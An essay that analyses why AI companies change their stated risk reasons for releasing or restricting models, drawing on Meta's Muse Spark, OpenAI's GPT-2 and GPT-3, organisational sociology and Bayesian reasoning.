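# What changes in AI companies' stated risk reasons reveal about their incentives

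## Stated risk reasons and the rival explanations for changing them

AI companies decide who may use each model and on what terms, and they usually explain the decision in public. Many of these explanations cite a danger, such as the chance that the model might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Companies sometimes change their explanations because they have learned something about the danger, and sometimes because their business has changed. An outsider who reads only the announcements can have trouble telling which.

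In June 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Bloomberg that Muse Spark, a model Meta had launched in April, "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training". Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* gave these risks as the reason the model stayed closed. By 10 August, Meta was promising to let anyone download a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

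### Reason, decision and belief

A stated risk reason is the danger or safety consideration that a company gives in public for restricting or releasing a model. It differs from the decision, which is what the company does with the model, and from the belief, which is how likely and how severe people in the company think the harm would be. Outsiders can read the reason and see most of the decision, but they have to infer the belief.

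Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a company uses a safety test to decide whether to publish each model, and one model fails and the next passes. The company's decision changes but its reason doesn't, and its staff may still believe the same things about the danger of publishing a model that fails. Part of Meta's reversal may be of this kind. The reversal is also smaller than the two statements suggest. Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* quotes an Axios story from the April launch, which reported that Meta already planned to release a version under an open-source licence.

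Meta's tests give some support to Wang's account. Like other large developers, Meta has a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The version in force in April covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. It allows Meta to deploy a model that reaches "high risk" in any of these areas only after building and checking safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the testers could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and they rated it high risk. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter persistent abusers, and began monitoring users' behaviour over longer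 periods. With those safeguards, Meta lowered the rating for the model's use inside its own assistant, Meta AI.

Detection and monitoring work only while the model runs on servers that Meta controls, so a downloaded copy would lack them. The reason Wang gave in June therefore fits a finding that Meta had published weeks earlier. When Meta released a downloadable model in October, it wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had extra safety training and met its framework's thresholds for release. If the training worked, Meta applied the same rule to two different models. But the thresholds or the tests may instead have become easier between April and October, and outsiders are poorly placed to find out. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Second key update*, counted 12 companies that published safety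 frameworks in 2025 and called their commitments difficult to verify externally.

Dual-use capabilities, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends, complicate both the testing and the stated reasons. Troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, which Meta's testers measured, helps a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner in the same way. One test result can therefore support opposite reasons. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a company can cite this as a reason to restrict the model to trusted defenders. It can also argue, as Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, that wide access to such tools makes systems more secure because more people find and repair the flaws. A company could switch from one argument to the other without learning anything new about the model.

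### Ways of releasing a model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can use, to fully open ones, whose every component is public. Five arrangements matter most for the companies' reasons, and they differ in how well they contain misuse and in how much money they make for the developer.

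If a company keeps a model for internal use only, outsiders cannot misuse it unless they steal it. The company does not sell access, but it can still use the model in its own research and products. Nobody else can examine the model, however, and Solaiman warns that power becomes concentrated in a few rich organisations. In his essay, Zuckerberg uses this concentration of power as a risk reason for release. He argues that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

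A developer can limit access to vetted partners. In 2019 OpenAI worked with four research organisations that analysed the unreleased full-size version of GPT-2, its text generator, for problems such as bias and use by extremists. Vetting works best when partners use the model on the developer's servers, because the developer can then withdraw access. Solaiman notes that partners who hold the weights can pass them on. A small group of partners brings in little money unless each pays a great deal.

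Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. The company can track users, limit how fast they send requests and cut them off. It can also charge for every request, which is how the closed-model companies earn money from their best systems. These controls offer incomplete protection. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still got past models' safeguards about half the time.

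In a staged release, a company releases a model in steps so that it can observe the effects between them. The steps can be increasing model sizes, as when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 1.5 billion. They can also be widening audiences. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes giving outside auditors and expert testers access before the general public. Staging fails if the model leaks between steps, as happened with Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered it on its own servers. Staging mostly delays revenue. How much the company eventually earns depends on the final form of release, which for GPT-2 was a free download.

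Open weights are the trained parameters of a model, published so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The term is narrower than "open source", since the company may withhold the training data and much of the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that a developer cannot recall weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. Developers also find it hard to protect direct income from an open model, because other firms can host it. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, it listed seven outside platforms that offered the model. The returns to the developer are indirect. Nolan observes that Meta's earlier open models, the Llama family, gave it influence over the wider AI industry even as rivals took more revenue by selling access.

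The features that let a company cut off abusive users often also let it charge customers, so one decision can serve both motives. OpenAI gave both reasons in 2020, when it offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through a paid API. Its published answers to common questions listed three main reasons for not open-sourcing the model, and the first was that selling the technology would help pay for its work. Its announcement, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, also called an API "inherently safer" than an open-source release, where the developer cannot adjust access if harmful uses appear. The choice of an API is therefore little evidence of which reason mattered more.

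### Four explanations for a changed reason

Genuine updating means that new evidence changed the company's belief about risk, and the company changed its stated reason to match. GPT-2 is a fairly clear case. By August 2019 OpenAI had research in which 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. It wrote that such results made it more cautious. It also said that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version it had just released, could change its plan to publish the largest version. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no significant misuse and that this gave it the confidence to publish the full model. Naming the relevant evidence beforehand makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards, although OpenAI still decided how much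 misuse counted as significant.

Motivated belief is a sincerely held belief about risk that incentives have helped to shape. People look harder for flaws in findings they dislike and stop looking once they have an answer that suits them. Incentives can shape beliefs more when there is less evidence. Zuckerberg points out in his essay that few historical precedents indicate how likely AI-assisted biological attacks are. People can honestly find that thin record reassuring if their company gains from openness, or alarming if it sells access.

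In commercial reframing, a company's business interests change but its belief about risk does not, and it picks a reason that fits the new interests. It can do this without saying anything false, by emphasizing a different one of several true reasons. In Nolan's commercial reading of Meta's August announcement, the company's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. That reading gives Meta a motive for opening its weights, but it doesn't show whether anyone's view of biological risk had changed by then.

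Outside pressure comes from governments or law. A company may change its reason because a regulator demands it, because a statute favours one kind of release, or because it wants official support. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, connected Meta's October release with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. The connection looks weak for this model, because the exemption covers only truly open-source models that pose no "systemic risk". Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, places the exemption's limit where frontier models begin. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and carries Meta's own licence, with commercial terms, so it may meet neither condition. The law could matter more for smaller models, such as the 30-billion-parameter one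 that Meta released in August under a standard open-source licence.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose a company wants to open its weights for business reasons and therefore pays for better safeguards. New tests show that the safeguards work, and the staff who had worried about release worry less. They changed their minds because of evidence, but the company paid for that evidence, and chose which evidence to collect, for business reasons. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open could have come about this way. If it did, the question of whether the change was "really" about safety or money would have no good answer, although one could still ask whether Meta would have kept the weights closed if the tests had gone badly.

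It is also hard to say what "the company" believes. A researcher who runs the biological tests, an executive who answers to investors and a lawyer who worries about liability may support the same decision for different reasons, and the public statement may match only one of those reasons, or none. Meta's two most prominent voices on AI differed in emphasis within a few months. In June, Wang said that biological risk had shown up in testing. In August, Zuckerberg acknowledged risks in releasing capable models but ranked the hoarding of powerful models above them, and proposed adjusting Meta's approach to biological risk if harmful examples began to emerge. In October, by Kitson's account, Wang explained that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, and performance is not a danger. Some apparent changes in a company's view may therefore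 reflect a change of speaker. The beliefs of Meta's independent directors could matter too, because according to the August essay they will approve the safety criteria for releases.

### Two inferences that fail

A reason that suits a company's business can still be true. OpenAI gained from saying that an API allows more control than a download, but the claim is correct, and Özcan and colleagues, who work at a think tank and have no model to sell, describe the same difference. Arguments for openness should also be judged on their merits, whether or not they come from a company that benefits from them, such as Meta. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing their weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world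 where such models stay closed and well guarded. The numbers can be disputed. The post nevertheless takes seriously the argument that open models could reduce still larger risks from later systems by speeding up safety research and alerting society to the danger.

A company's stated reason can stay the same while the facts behind it change, so consistency alone is not grounds for trust. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year. The shorter the lag, the sooner a would-be attacker can download something comparable to the model a company is withholding, and the less protection withholding it provides. OpenAI faced an early form of this problem in 2019, when it had spoken with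 more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A company that defends a closed release today with the same reason it gave several years ago may have confirmed that the reason still holds, or it may never have checked. The same is true of a company that has kept praising openness in the same terms while the results of its own biological tests became more worrying.

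## What organizational sociology predicts

Five sociological theories about how people and organisations explain their conduct apply to changes in AI companies' stated risk reasons. Each attributes the change to a different cause, and none assumes that anyone is lying. Each also predicts patterns that an outsider can look for: the direction and timing of the change, whether the company gives different audiences different reasons, and whether its conduct changes too.

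### Reasons that an audience will accept

In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive*, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940) proposed studying what stated motives do among other people, rather than treating them, as most people do, as honest or dishonest reports of something inside the speaker. He argued that listeners use a stated motive to judge what the speaker will do next. In this sense, people avow motives for themselves and impute them to others, and Mills tied these motives to particular social situations. A group's vocabulary of motive is the stock of answers it accepts when someone asks "why did you do that?" A board may accept "because it pays" as an answer that would prompt further questions at a public inquiry. Someone who has to answer to both can sincerely give each a different reason for the same act.

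An AI company also answers to several groups. Investors accept revenue as a reason for keeping a model closed, security officials accept the danger of helping an adversary, and software developers may accept neither. If Mills was right, a company's stated reason should change when its most important audience changes, and different audiences should hear different reasons for the same decision at the same time.

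He also thought that reasons could affect conduct. People often ask themselves beforehand how they could defend an act, and they may drop it if they find no acceptable answer. This makes the theory harder to test, because it fits whether or not conduct changes to match a new reason.

Mills offered an argument without data. Half a century later, *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) concluded that nobody had yet carried out the research programme he set out. Some work on companies has come close. In *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, Zajac and Westphal (1995) examined two kinds of explanation for chief executives' pay. A company can say that an incentive plan ties the executive's interests to those of shareholders, or that it helps attract and keep a talented person. Both explanations can be true of the same plan, just as OpenAI could truthfully cite both safety and revenue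 for its paid API in 2020. The explanation a company emphasizes may depend more on its readers than on the plan.

### Policies for display

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, applied Mills's idea to whole organisations. They argued that an organisation's departments, policies and official goals work like a person's avowed motives, presenting its activities in terms that outsiders recognise as responsible. Modern societies have strong expectations about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel office or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that such offices and programmes work. An organisation that meets the expectations gains legitimacy, which brings it money, staff and some protection against charges of negligence. For example, a no-smoking sign gives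 some of that protection even if nobody enforces it.

General rules often fit badly with daily work, and following them costs money. An organization can refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its official structure does not work, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan find a weakness in each response. A promise of reform, for instance, implies that the present arrangements are unacceptable. The more stable solution is decoupling, a gap between the policies an organization displays to outsiders and what it does. Managers state goals vaguely, leave the work to professionals they don't closely supervise, and avoid collecting figures that would show how well the policy performs. Outsiders often cooperate by accepting credentials and official categories at face value.

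Decoupling does not require cynicism. The people involved assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in a policy may work hard to get good results by informal means. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do worse overall.

The theory predicts less decoupling where customers can easily judge the product, and more where results are hard to assess, as in schools and research units. An AI company fits both descriptions. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but when no attack happens, nobody can easily tell whether a safeguard prevented one. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect decoupling in a company's risk policies than in its products.

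Organizational sociology predicts that AI companies' stated risk reasons will change after laws, professional standards or public expectations change, while their conduct will change less and later. It also predicts that companies will prefer wording that is hard to check and will resist close inspection. Timing is not always a reliable guide, because powerful organizations help write the standards they then meet. Meyer and Rowan's example is car makers, which try to influence the legal definition of an adequate car. Similarly, an AI company's new language may come before a law that the company lobbied for. Meyer and Rowan's paper offers propositions for others to test and, like Mills's, contains no data of its own.

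### Talk that compensates for action

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), which draws on case studies of Swedish organisations, including local governments. Such organisations cannot satisfy all the demands they face by acting, but they can satisfy some groups with what they say, others with what they formally decide, and others with what they do. A town council might promise cleaner air to one group of voters while building a road for another. Brunsson called this organised hypocrisy, a term he meant more to describe how organisations cope with conflict than to condemn them.

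Meyer and Rowan argue that an organization's words and conduct are only loosely connected, while Brunsson argues that they can move in opposite directions because talk compensates for action. A promise about clean air makes a road easier to build because it gives the road's opponents something. For AI, Brunsson's account predicts that a company will talk most about danger when it is doing what worried people least want, such as releasing a more capable model or expanding its computing capacity.

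However, an honest company might show the same pattern. More capable models can be more dangerous, so a company that reports its beliefs accurately would also issue graver warnings at a major launch. Looking at models the company holds back would help distinguish the two explanations. A company that believes a model is dangerous has reason to warn about similar models whether or not it releases its own. If warnings mainly compensate for the company's actions, they should fade when it is already acting cautiously.

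Organisations can also answer conflicting demands with a single vague statement. In *Laying a Smoke Screen*, Meyer and Höllerer studied how listed companies in Austria took up two conflicting management ideas, shareholder value and corporate social responsibility, and identified ambiguity as one strategic response. An AI company could use a phrase such as "responsible openness" in this way, because supporters of open weights and supporters of restrictions could each read it as agreement. The fact that many companies give the same reason is therefore weak evidence that any one of them means it.

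### Why companies come to sound alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become similar. They defined a field as organisations that deal with or watch one another, such as competitors, suppliers and regulators. They described three pressures that cause this similarity. Governments and powerful partners can force organisations to adopt a practice. Organisations that are unsure what to do can copy others that seem successful. Professionals who share training and networks can carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

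DiMaggio and Powell, also in a theoretical paper, hypothesised that an organisation copies others more when it is unsure how to achieve its goals. AI developers are in that position with severe risks, since they have little experience of which safeguards are enough. They also hire from a small pool of specialists, who often move between companies.

AI developers' safety frameworks are similar in structure. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. The documents have different names, including Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework, but each is built around thresholds of dangerous capability. Developers may have adopted this structure because of the summit, imitation or shared professional ideas, or because they sensibly judged it the best method available.

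If companies imitate each other, a new reason should spread from a prominent company to others in similar words, including to companies whose own models and test results give them less cause to use it. Companies can also change their reasons at the same time because the same alarming study changed their minds. In that case they should cite the same evidence, and those with different test results should still give different reasons.

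### Accepting a little more risk each time

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the official records and interviewed participants for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the managers and engineers had largely followed their own rules, and that over several years they had come to accept a danger the shuttle's designers had never intended to allow. Her conclusion differed from that of many people, who thought managers at the US space agency, NASA, had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

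The process began in 1981, when a shuttle returned with a seal that hot gas had partly eroded. Engineers found that the joint had still held, calculated that it could survive more damage than they had seen, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights returned with damaged seals, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, and each successful flight seemed to support their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove from their data that cold would make the seals fail, and their managers reversed the recommendation.

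Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that specialization keeps people in any one part of an organization from seeing the whole, even when no one intends to conceal anything. Specialists at NASA and its contractors saw different pieces of the problem, and the reports that reached senior managers left out much of the detail. In an AI company, a biologist may know that a test has become easier, while the person who writes the release announcement knows only that the model passed. The announcement could then be misleading even though both people were honest.

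This theory predicts that a company will accept slightly more risk at each step and cite the absence of visible harm at the step before. Staged release relies on a similar inference, which can be sound. Its soundness depends largely on whether the company decides beforehand what would make it stop, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-2, or decides what is acceptable only after seeing the results, as the shuttle engineers did.

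Structural secrecy and decoupling both predict that a company's account of its own changes will leave some out. Only decoupling gives a reason to expect embarrassing changes to be omitted more often than flattering ones. Zhu used this difference to test the two theories on the revision of AI safety frameworks.

### Executive pay and shareholder value

The best-known measurements of companies that adopt a policy without carrying it out come from corporate governance. During the late twentieth century, many large American companies announced long-term incentive plans, which reward executives for results over several years. Investors liked the plans because they were meant to make executives care about shareholders. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of the largest US companies over two decades and measured separately whether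 each company adopted a plan and whether it then used the plan to reward its chief executive. A substantial number adopted plans but made little or no use of them.

The gap was more common in companies with powerful chief executives or poor performance. Both findings make sense if the plans partly served to calm shareholders. A company with poor results has more need to reassure its shareholders, and a powerful chief executive can more easily avoid pay that depends on performance. Westphal and Zajac also found that early adopters were more likely to be trying to align executives with shareholders, while later adopters may have wanted the legitimacy that the plans had acquired by then. If AI companies behave similarly, the first company to give a particular risk reason is more likely to act on it than companies that give it later.

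*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), a later study of more than 400 companies over ten years by the same two researchers, found that shareholders could react favourably to plans that companies had announced but not put into effect. Adopting a plan in name only could also prevent reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. A policy adopted only for show can therefore do harm if it satisfies people who would otherwise have demanded something stronger.

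German law and custom treated a large company as responsible to its employees and to society as well as to its owners, but in the 1990s many companies began to announce that they would put shareholder value first. Fiss and Zajac (2004) traced this change in 112 of the largest publicly traded companies, which made up over 80% of the German stock market's value in 1990. Two German-speaking coders read the annual reports from 1990 to 2000. They counted a company as espousing the new aim only if it used the English phrase "shareholder value" or its German equivalent, and their agreement was high, at 0.916. No company used this language in 1990, but more than 60% had done so by 2000.

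The researchers measured conduct by looking for three practices that serve shareholders: management control systems tied to the company's value, stock options for managers, and international accounting standards, which make it harder to hide reserves. Some companies adopted the language without the practices, though this was less likely where powerful owners or managers were committed to serving shareholders. Adopting the language also depended on who ran the company. In one of the statistical models, a company whose chief executive had a degree in economics or law had about six times the odds of adopting it in a given year. Such executives may have believed what they wrote. A company's stated reasons can therefore change because its leaders or owners have changed.

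Fiss and Zajac say they cannot tell why managers let words and practice diverge. Some may have been protecting their own careers, while others may have thought that outsiders did not understand what was best for the company. Their measure also recorded only whether a company had a stock option plan. The American study had shown that companies can adopt an incentive plan and hardly use it, so some of the German companies counted as having changed their conduct may have changed it only on paper.

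In a second study of German companies, *The Symbolic Management of Strategic Change* (2006), Fiss and Zajac examined how companies described the change. They found that companies chose language that suited their particular stakeholders' preferences, as Mills's work suggests they would. Some of what companies espoused again differed from what they implemented. The stock market responded positively when companies framed the change in socially accepted terms. All these studies concern pay and corporate governance, where an outsider can count stock options or check an accounting standard. AI companies' risk policies are harder to check, so these studies are a poor guide to the size of the gap between words and actions in AI.

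### The predictions side by side

The table sets the theories against genuine updating. The last column marks explanations that predict much the same thing.

| Explanation | Direction of change | Timing | Differences between audiences | Does conduct follow words? | Hard to separate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabularies of motive | Towards reasons that the main audience accepts | When the main audience changes | Different reasons for the same decision | Sometimes | Decoupling, if conduct is hidden |
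| Decoupling | Towards accepted standards, with less notice of unfavourable changes | After laws, standards or public expectations change | Formal policy for outsiders, informal practice inside | Little or late | Organised hypocrisy; ordinary delay |
| Organised hypocrisy | Towards more caution in talk as action becomes less cautious | Around a disputed action | Some groups get words, others get action | No, it tends to go the other way | Decoupling; honest warnings about a riskier model |
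| Imitation | Towards the wording of prominent companies | Soon after a leading company changes, or a new rule appears | Small, but rivals sound alike | More often among early adopters | Genuine updating from shared evidence |
| Structural secrecy and normalised deviance | Towards accepting more risk, with gaps in the account that favour neither direction | Gradually, after each step without visible harm | Unplanned differences between departments | Usually, as both drift together | Genuine updating; motivated belief |
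| Genuine updating | Wherever the evidence points | After new evidence | The same underlying reason for everyone | Yes | Imitation; normalised deviance |

Companies' statements alone are not enough to tell several of these theories apart. Suppose a company stops citing the danger of biological weapons soon after a new law makes cybersecurity the main public concern. Mills would expect this because the audience has changed, and Meyer and Rowan would expect it because the accepted standard has changed. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether the company's biological testing changed too, and even that may not be enough, because Mills allows conduct to change or stay the same.

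Records of conduct over a long enough period make it easier to distinguish decoupling from organised hypocrisy. If words and conduct are disconnected, as in decoupling, cautious talk should be about as common before careful decisions as before risky ones. Organised hypocrisy means that talk compensates for action, so cautious talk should be more common before risky decisions. A single launch is consistent with either theory, however dramatic the warning that accompanies it.

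Normalised deviance and genuine updating are the hardest to tell apart, because the people involved would describe them in the same way. In both cases, staff look at evidence, conclude that the risk is lower than they had feared, and act on that conclusion. The two differ in how good the inference is, but the shuttle engineers' inference looked sound to most of them until the accident. People with motivated beliefs would also think they were learning.

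### Whether talk binds a company later

Decoupling may not last. A company that announces a policy for show gives its critics a standard to hold it to, and it may hire people who take the policy seriously. Fiss and Zajac themselves suggested in their 2006 study, quoted in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012), that a company can talk without acting only for a limited time. Outsiders may force it to comply, and insiders may come to see themselves differently. On this view, a gap between words and conduct could be an early stage of real change.

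Haack and colleagues looked for this process among banks that had adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for judging the social and environmental effects of large projects such as dams and mines. Ten banks launched the standard in 2003 after campaigns by environmental groups, and by May 2012 it had 77 adopters. The researchers conducted 42 interviews and coded more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. At first the banks presented the standard as a success that had spread quickly across the industry, while critics called it a failure because banks signed it and carried on as before. Over time, a third account replaced both, in which the banks were gradually committing themselves and still had work to do. The banks thereby indirectly admitted the gap between the standard and their practice, and promised to close it. The researchers call this "tentative evidence" that hypocrisy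 is a passing phase.

The study's conclusion is tentative because it mainly measured what people said about implementation, and a bank that talks about gradual commitment may not be acting on it. Meyer and Rowan had already listed promising future reform as one way an organisation can respond when its policies and its work do not match. BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors the banks, continued to report poor compliance at individual projects.

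The German companies offer some support for the idea that practices follow language after a delay. The language of shareholder value appeared in 1992, none of the matching practices appeared before 1993, and companies seldom adopted a practice before they adopted the language. A study of 1992 alone would therefore have found only the language. The American pay plans suggest instead that the gap could last, because symbolic adoption could reduce the pressure for real reform.

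Whether a company acts on its stated commitments may depend largely on whether someone with power wants it to. In Germany, committed banks and other corporate owners had the power to insist on shareholder value and stood to profit from it. Safety restrictions usually cost an AI company's investors money, at least in the short run, so pressure to honour them would have to come from staff, customers or governments. Governments have begun to apply some. Zhu notes that the European Union and California now use safety frameworks to hold developers to account.

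If public statements can bind a company, the company has a reason to change them before they do. It has little reason to revise a commitment that doesn't affect what it does. So when a company weakens a published commitment, one possible explanation is that the commitment had started to constrain it, or soon would have. In that case, the old wording may have been more sincere, or at least more effective, than a critic would assume from seeing the company abandon it.

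## Weighing a changed reason with probability

Most observations about a changed reason fit more than one explanation. Probability theory offers a way to weigh such evidence, starting with how probable each observation would be under each explanation.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

An observer who compares two explanations begins with prior odds, meaning how probable one is relative to the other before the evidence comes in. Each observation then has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that observation is under one explanation than under the other. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after the evidence:

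posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks genuine updating and commercial reframing are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The observer then learns something that would happen 60% of the time under updating and 30% of the time under reframing. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1 and the probability of updating rises from one half to two thirds. If the observation had a 60% chance under both explanations, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. A fact that fits one explanation is therefore evidence for it only if the fact is less likely under the other.

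### An invented example

This example uses an invented company and invented numbers. The company stops publishing its models' weights and begins to cite the danger of biological weapons. An observer knows that the change came soon after a study found new evidence of the danger. The change also suited the business, because the company had just begun to sell access to its models. A year later, the company kept both its reason and the restriction, even though rivals with open models were taking its customers.

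The table gives the probability of each observation under three explanations.

| Observation | Genuine updating | Commercial reframing | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change followed new risk evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The company kept the reason when it became costly | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The change suited the business | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| All three, if independent | 0.21 | 0.054 | 0.17 |

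The 0.5 in the third row is based on the idea that what the evidence shows is unrelated to a company's finances, so a company that follows the evidence will find the result convenient about half the time. The last row is the product of the three numbers above it. Multiplying them is valid only if the observations are independent under each explanation, meaning that if the explanation is true, learning one observation does not change the probability of the others.

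The first comparison is between updating and reframing, with equal prior odds. The likelihood ratios are 2, 3.5 and about 0.56, and their product is about 3.9, which gives updating a probability of about 80%. The second observation raises that probability most, because a company that did not mean its stated reason would have had little motive to keep making sacrifices for it. The commercial convenience of the change counts against updating, but on its own it would lower the probability only from 50% to about 36%.

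Motivated belief, which is sincere but self-serving, is a third possible explanation. If all three explanations have equal prior probability, the probability of updating falls to about 48%, with motivated belief at 39% and reframing at 12%. The observer has learned nothing new about the company, and updating is still 3.9 times as probable as reframing. The earlier figure of 80% was too high because it assumed that no third explanation was possible.

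Part of the fall comes from the starting point, because updating has a prior of one third when there are three equally likely explanations and one half when there are two. If the observer instead keeps updating at one half and divides the other half between the two rivals, updating ends at about 65%. Omitting an explanation therefore inflates confidence in the others, especially when the omitted one would have predicted the observations well. Motivated belief predicts these three observations almost as well as updating does. The calculation still leaves out pressure from governments and law, and adding it would lower all three probabilities unless the observations would be impossible under that explanation.

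The method also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a company can learn something about risk and have a business motive at the same time. To account for this, an observer can ask which cause the change depended on, or add the combination as another explanation with its own row of probabilities.

People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about the company. In the version with two explanations, a sceptic who gives updating a prior of 25% ends at 56%, and a sympathiser who starts at 75% ends at 92%. Both need to justify their priors with other evidence, such as how the company has behaved before.

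The numbers in the table would be rough guesses in any real case, and people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to compare people's reactions with what the evidence justified. Someone who reads company announcements closely regularly finds weak evidence, such as a dropped adjective or a suspicious date, and is likely to make too much of it.

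### Observations that overlap

Observations are often not independent, and the simplest mistake is to count the same one twice. If a company defends its costly restriction in a blog post and its chief executive repeats the defence in an interview the next day, an observer might count two separate signs of commitment. Using the ratio of 3.5 twice would raise the probability of updating from 80% to 93%, although the interview added almost no evidence.

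Two different observations can also be connected. A company that has publicly tied its new reason to a well-known study may find it embarrassing to drop the reason later, whether or not anyone there believed it. Suppose that the chance of keeping a costly reason still averages 0.2 across all reframing companies, but is 0.5 for those that changed their reason after new evidence. The probability of all three observations under reframing then rises from 0.054 to 0.135. If their probability under updating stays the same, the probability that the company was updating falls from 80% to 61%.

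The two observations together would instead be stronger evidence for updating than the table implies if companies that are reframing and wait for a convenient study are especially quick to abandon their reason when it costs them money. So the observer has to ask how probable each new observation is, given the explanation and everything already counted.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists who study single cases, such as the outbreak of one war, use a method called process tracing, in which they look for traces that a proposed cause would have left at each step leading to the outcome. In *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett describes four kinds of test that such traces can provide and notes that the scheme draws informally on Bayesian logic, the reasoning set out above. Two of the four tests correspond to extreme likelihood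 ratios.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. Genuine updating requires that the decision-makers had the new risk evidence before the company changed its reason. Suppose that, allowing for errors in the record, this is true in 98% of cases of updating and 60% of cases of reframing. Passing then favours updating by about 1.6 to 1, while failing favours reframing by 20 to 1. Meta's account of why it kept Muse Spark closed passes a test of this kind because the finding of high biological risk came first. A company would fail if it commissioned its first biological tests after announcing that biological risk had changed its mind.

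Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only somewhat. BetterEvaluation, a site about evaluation methods, traces the name to a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. For commercial reframing, the smoking gun might be an internal memo, written before the change, in which executives agree that their view of the danger is the same but that a new public reason would help sell access. If such a memo turned up in 20% of cases of reframing and 1% of cases of updating, finding it would favour reframing by 20 to 1. Not finding it would favour updating by only about 1.2 to 1, because executives rarely write such things down and outsiders rarely see what they write.

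These ratios depend on how sure the observer is of the facts. A memo of doubtful origin, or a test report the company could have backdated, changes the odds much less. Evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the others would settle the question, but BetterEvaluation observes that evaluators rarely have it.

### Changes of mind that an outsider could predict

The tests so far apply to one change at a time. A series of changes offers another kind of evidence, because a rational person cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction.

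Suppose a company's safety staff think there is a 60% chance that they can open a model without serious harm, and they are waiting for a test result. If they were sure that the result would bring them to 80%, they would already have reason to believe 80%. They can expect the result to change their belief, but the average of their possible future beliefs, weighted by probability, has to equal their current belief. For example, the test might be equally likely to take them to 80% or to 40%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

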